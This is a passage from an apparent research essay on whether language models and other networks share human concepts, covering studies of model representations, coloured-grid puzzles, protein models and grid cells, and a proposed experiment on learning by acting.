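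Xu, Zhang and colleagues also compared LLaMA3-70B with 66 other models. The better a model was at naming things from descriptions, the more its arrangement of concepts resembled LLaMA3-70B's, with a correlation of 0.87. Weak models differed from it in various ways. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that convergence will increase with ability, but models could also converge because they learn from much the same text.

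These tests are poorly suited to finding unfamiliar categories. As *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes, the 1,854 objects are easy to name in English. If a model had a useful category with no English name, its members might not be on the list.

More recent models still differ from people when they choose their own words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", answers might include a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: bodily experience, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They checked whether models and people used each kind for the same words. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of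 people. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Larger models did no better, and a second experiment with 235 words gave almost the same result.

The models mentioned bodily experience about as often as people did, so their lack of bodies doesn't readily explain how they differed from people. They used verbal association more than people did and emotion less. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings on 14 given scales, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. The models therefore have most of the human distinctions available but use them differently. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, which Chlapanis and colleagues think may be partly due to overlapping training data.

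### Grouping puzzles by what to do

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked for categories that they had not asked the models to use. They used coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to new grids. The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of 16 human concepts, such as "Inside and Outside". The rule in one "Inside and Outside" puzzle might be to recolour the lines inside a container, and in another to remove the cells between two lines.

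A program built each puzzle from a *layout* (the opening scene), a *selector* (which objects to change) and an *action* (what to do to them). The researchers recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model, after it had read the three examples. They compared each puzzle with one that had the same label and one that had a different label, and checked whether the model's internal state was closer to its state for the puzzle with the same label. If a label played no part in how the model grouped puzzles, this would happen 50 per cent of the time.

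They did the same with VARC, a small network that had learned from these grids alone and had never seen any text.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, at the layer where action scores highest | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Human concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Puzzles with the same action may simply look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the test on puzzles with the same type of layout and closely matched visual features, including grid size, colours and the number of cells that change. Under the strictest matching, the score for action fell only to 71.6 per cent in Qwen and stayed at 86.4 per cent in VARC, compared with 60 per cent from visual features alone.

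Both networks therefore grouped puzzles more by the change to make than by the concept that people had in mind. This is weak support for the repertoire hypothesis, because the two networks had the same set of actions as each other and as a person solving the puzzles. The labels also overlap, because half of the 16 "concepts" are themselves operations, such as copying and counting. An independent annotator, choosing from the list of 16, named the intended concept for 96.75 per cent of the puzzles. People can therefore see the concepts, but they might also group the puzzles by action if they sorted them freely. Mondorf and colleagues add that they have not shown that the models rely on these groupings to solve anything.

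### Inherited categories

Language models are difficult to use as evidence mainly because people wrote the text they learn from. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that to learn a language is to learn the categories built into it. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. That is enough text to describe almost everything people do with their hands many times over. Companies then train the models further on human feedback, from which the models can also pick up human categories.

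The topic of an article about dogs is roughly a natural latent of the article's two halves. Given the topic, the halves are more nearly independent, and a reader can work out the topic from either half. But the halves share a topic because a person with the concept of a dog wrote both. The same would be true of an article about Capricorn, although signs of the zodiac correspond to nothing in nature. A model that learns "Capricorn" from text has found real structure in what people write, but this is not evidence that other learners would need the category.

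Convergence and inheritance both predict that models will largely share human categories, so the results don't favour one over the other. They do count against the strongest form of the repertoire hypothesis, which holds that a learner must be able to perform human actions before it can form human concepts. They are compatible with the weaker version, which is about whole communities. People may have developed the category "graspable" because they have hands, and then passed it on in writing to a system that has none. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people inherit categories this way too, since anyone can acquire a concept from patterns of words as well as from seeing or grasping things.

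A language model may not keep the categories it learns from human text. While its task is to predict text, it needs the category "graspable" because writers use it. If it later works mainly on another task, has limited capacity, and uses tools that people lack, it may no longer need that category.

### Learning without human text

VARC is useful here because it can't have inherited its grouping from language. But people wrote the program that assembled its puzzles from a fixed set of actions, so the network may have rediscovered those actions. The convergence hypothesis would predict this, though the result comes from an environment that people designed.

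Protein sequences are a better test, since evolution produced them. In 2021 Alexander Rives and colleagues described a model trained to fill in missing parts of 250 million protein sequences. Its internal numbers contained information about features that biologists already used, such as which stretches coil into helices and which distant parts touch when the protein folds. Biologists can cut, mutate and crystallise proteins, while the model could not act on them at all, so this is fairly good evidence that different powers of intervention can lead to some of the same categories. However, Rives and colleagues were looking for features they already knew. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou extracted features from a similar model before comparing them with biologists' labels. Many matched known concepts, such as binding sites, and others matched no existing label. Some of the unmatched features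 may reflect gaps in the labels, and some may be categories that biologists have no use for.

We have so far learned less from systems that learn by acting. AlphaZero found many human chess concepts without human games, but it had the same moves available to it as human players. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of a simulated animal's position from its movements. Some of the network's units became active at points on a regular grid, much like the "grid cells" in mammals' brains, so the network and the brain seemed to have converged on a way of representing space. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2022 that such grids appear only if researchers make particular design choices, so the resemblance may come more from those choices than from the task of navigation.

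Researchers could avoid part of the problem by experimenting with current language models. After learning from text, many of these models also learn by acting, for instance by running programs and observing the results. Researchers could compare how a model's categories change during this stage with how they change in a copy that only reads records of the same sessions. Both would start with the same categories and see the same results. If the model that acted learned to distinguish kinds of program error that the copy still grouped together, the power to act would be the most likely cause.
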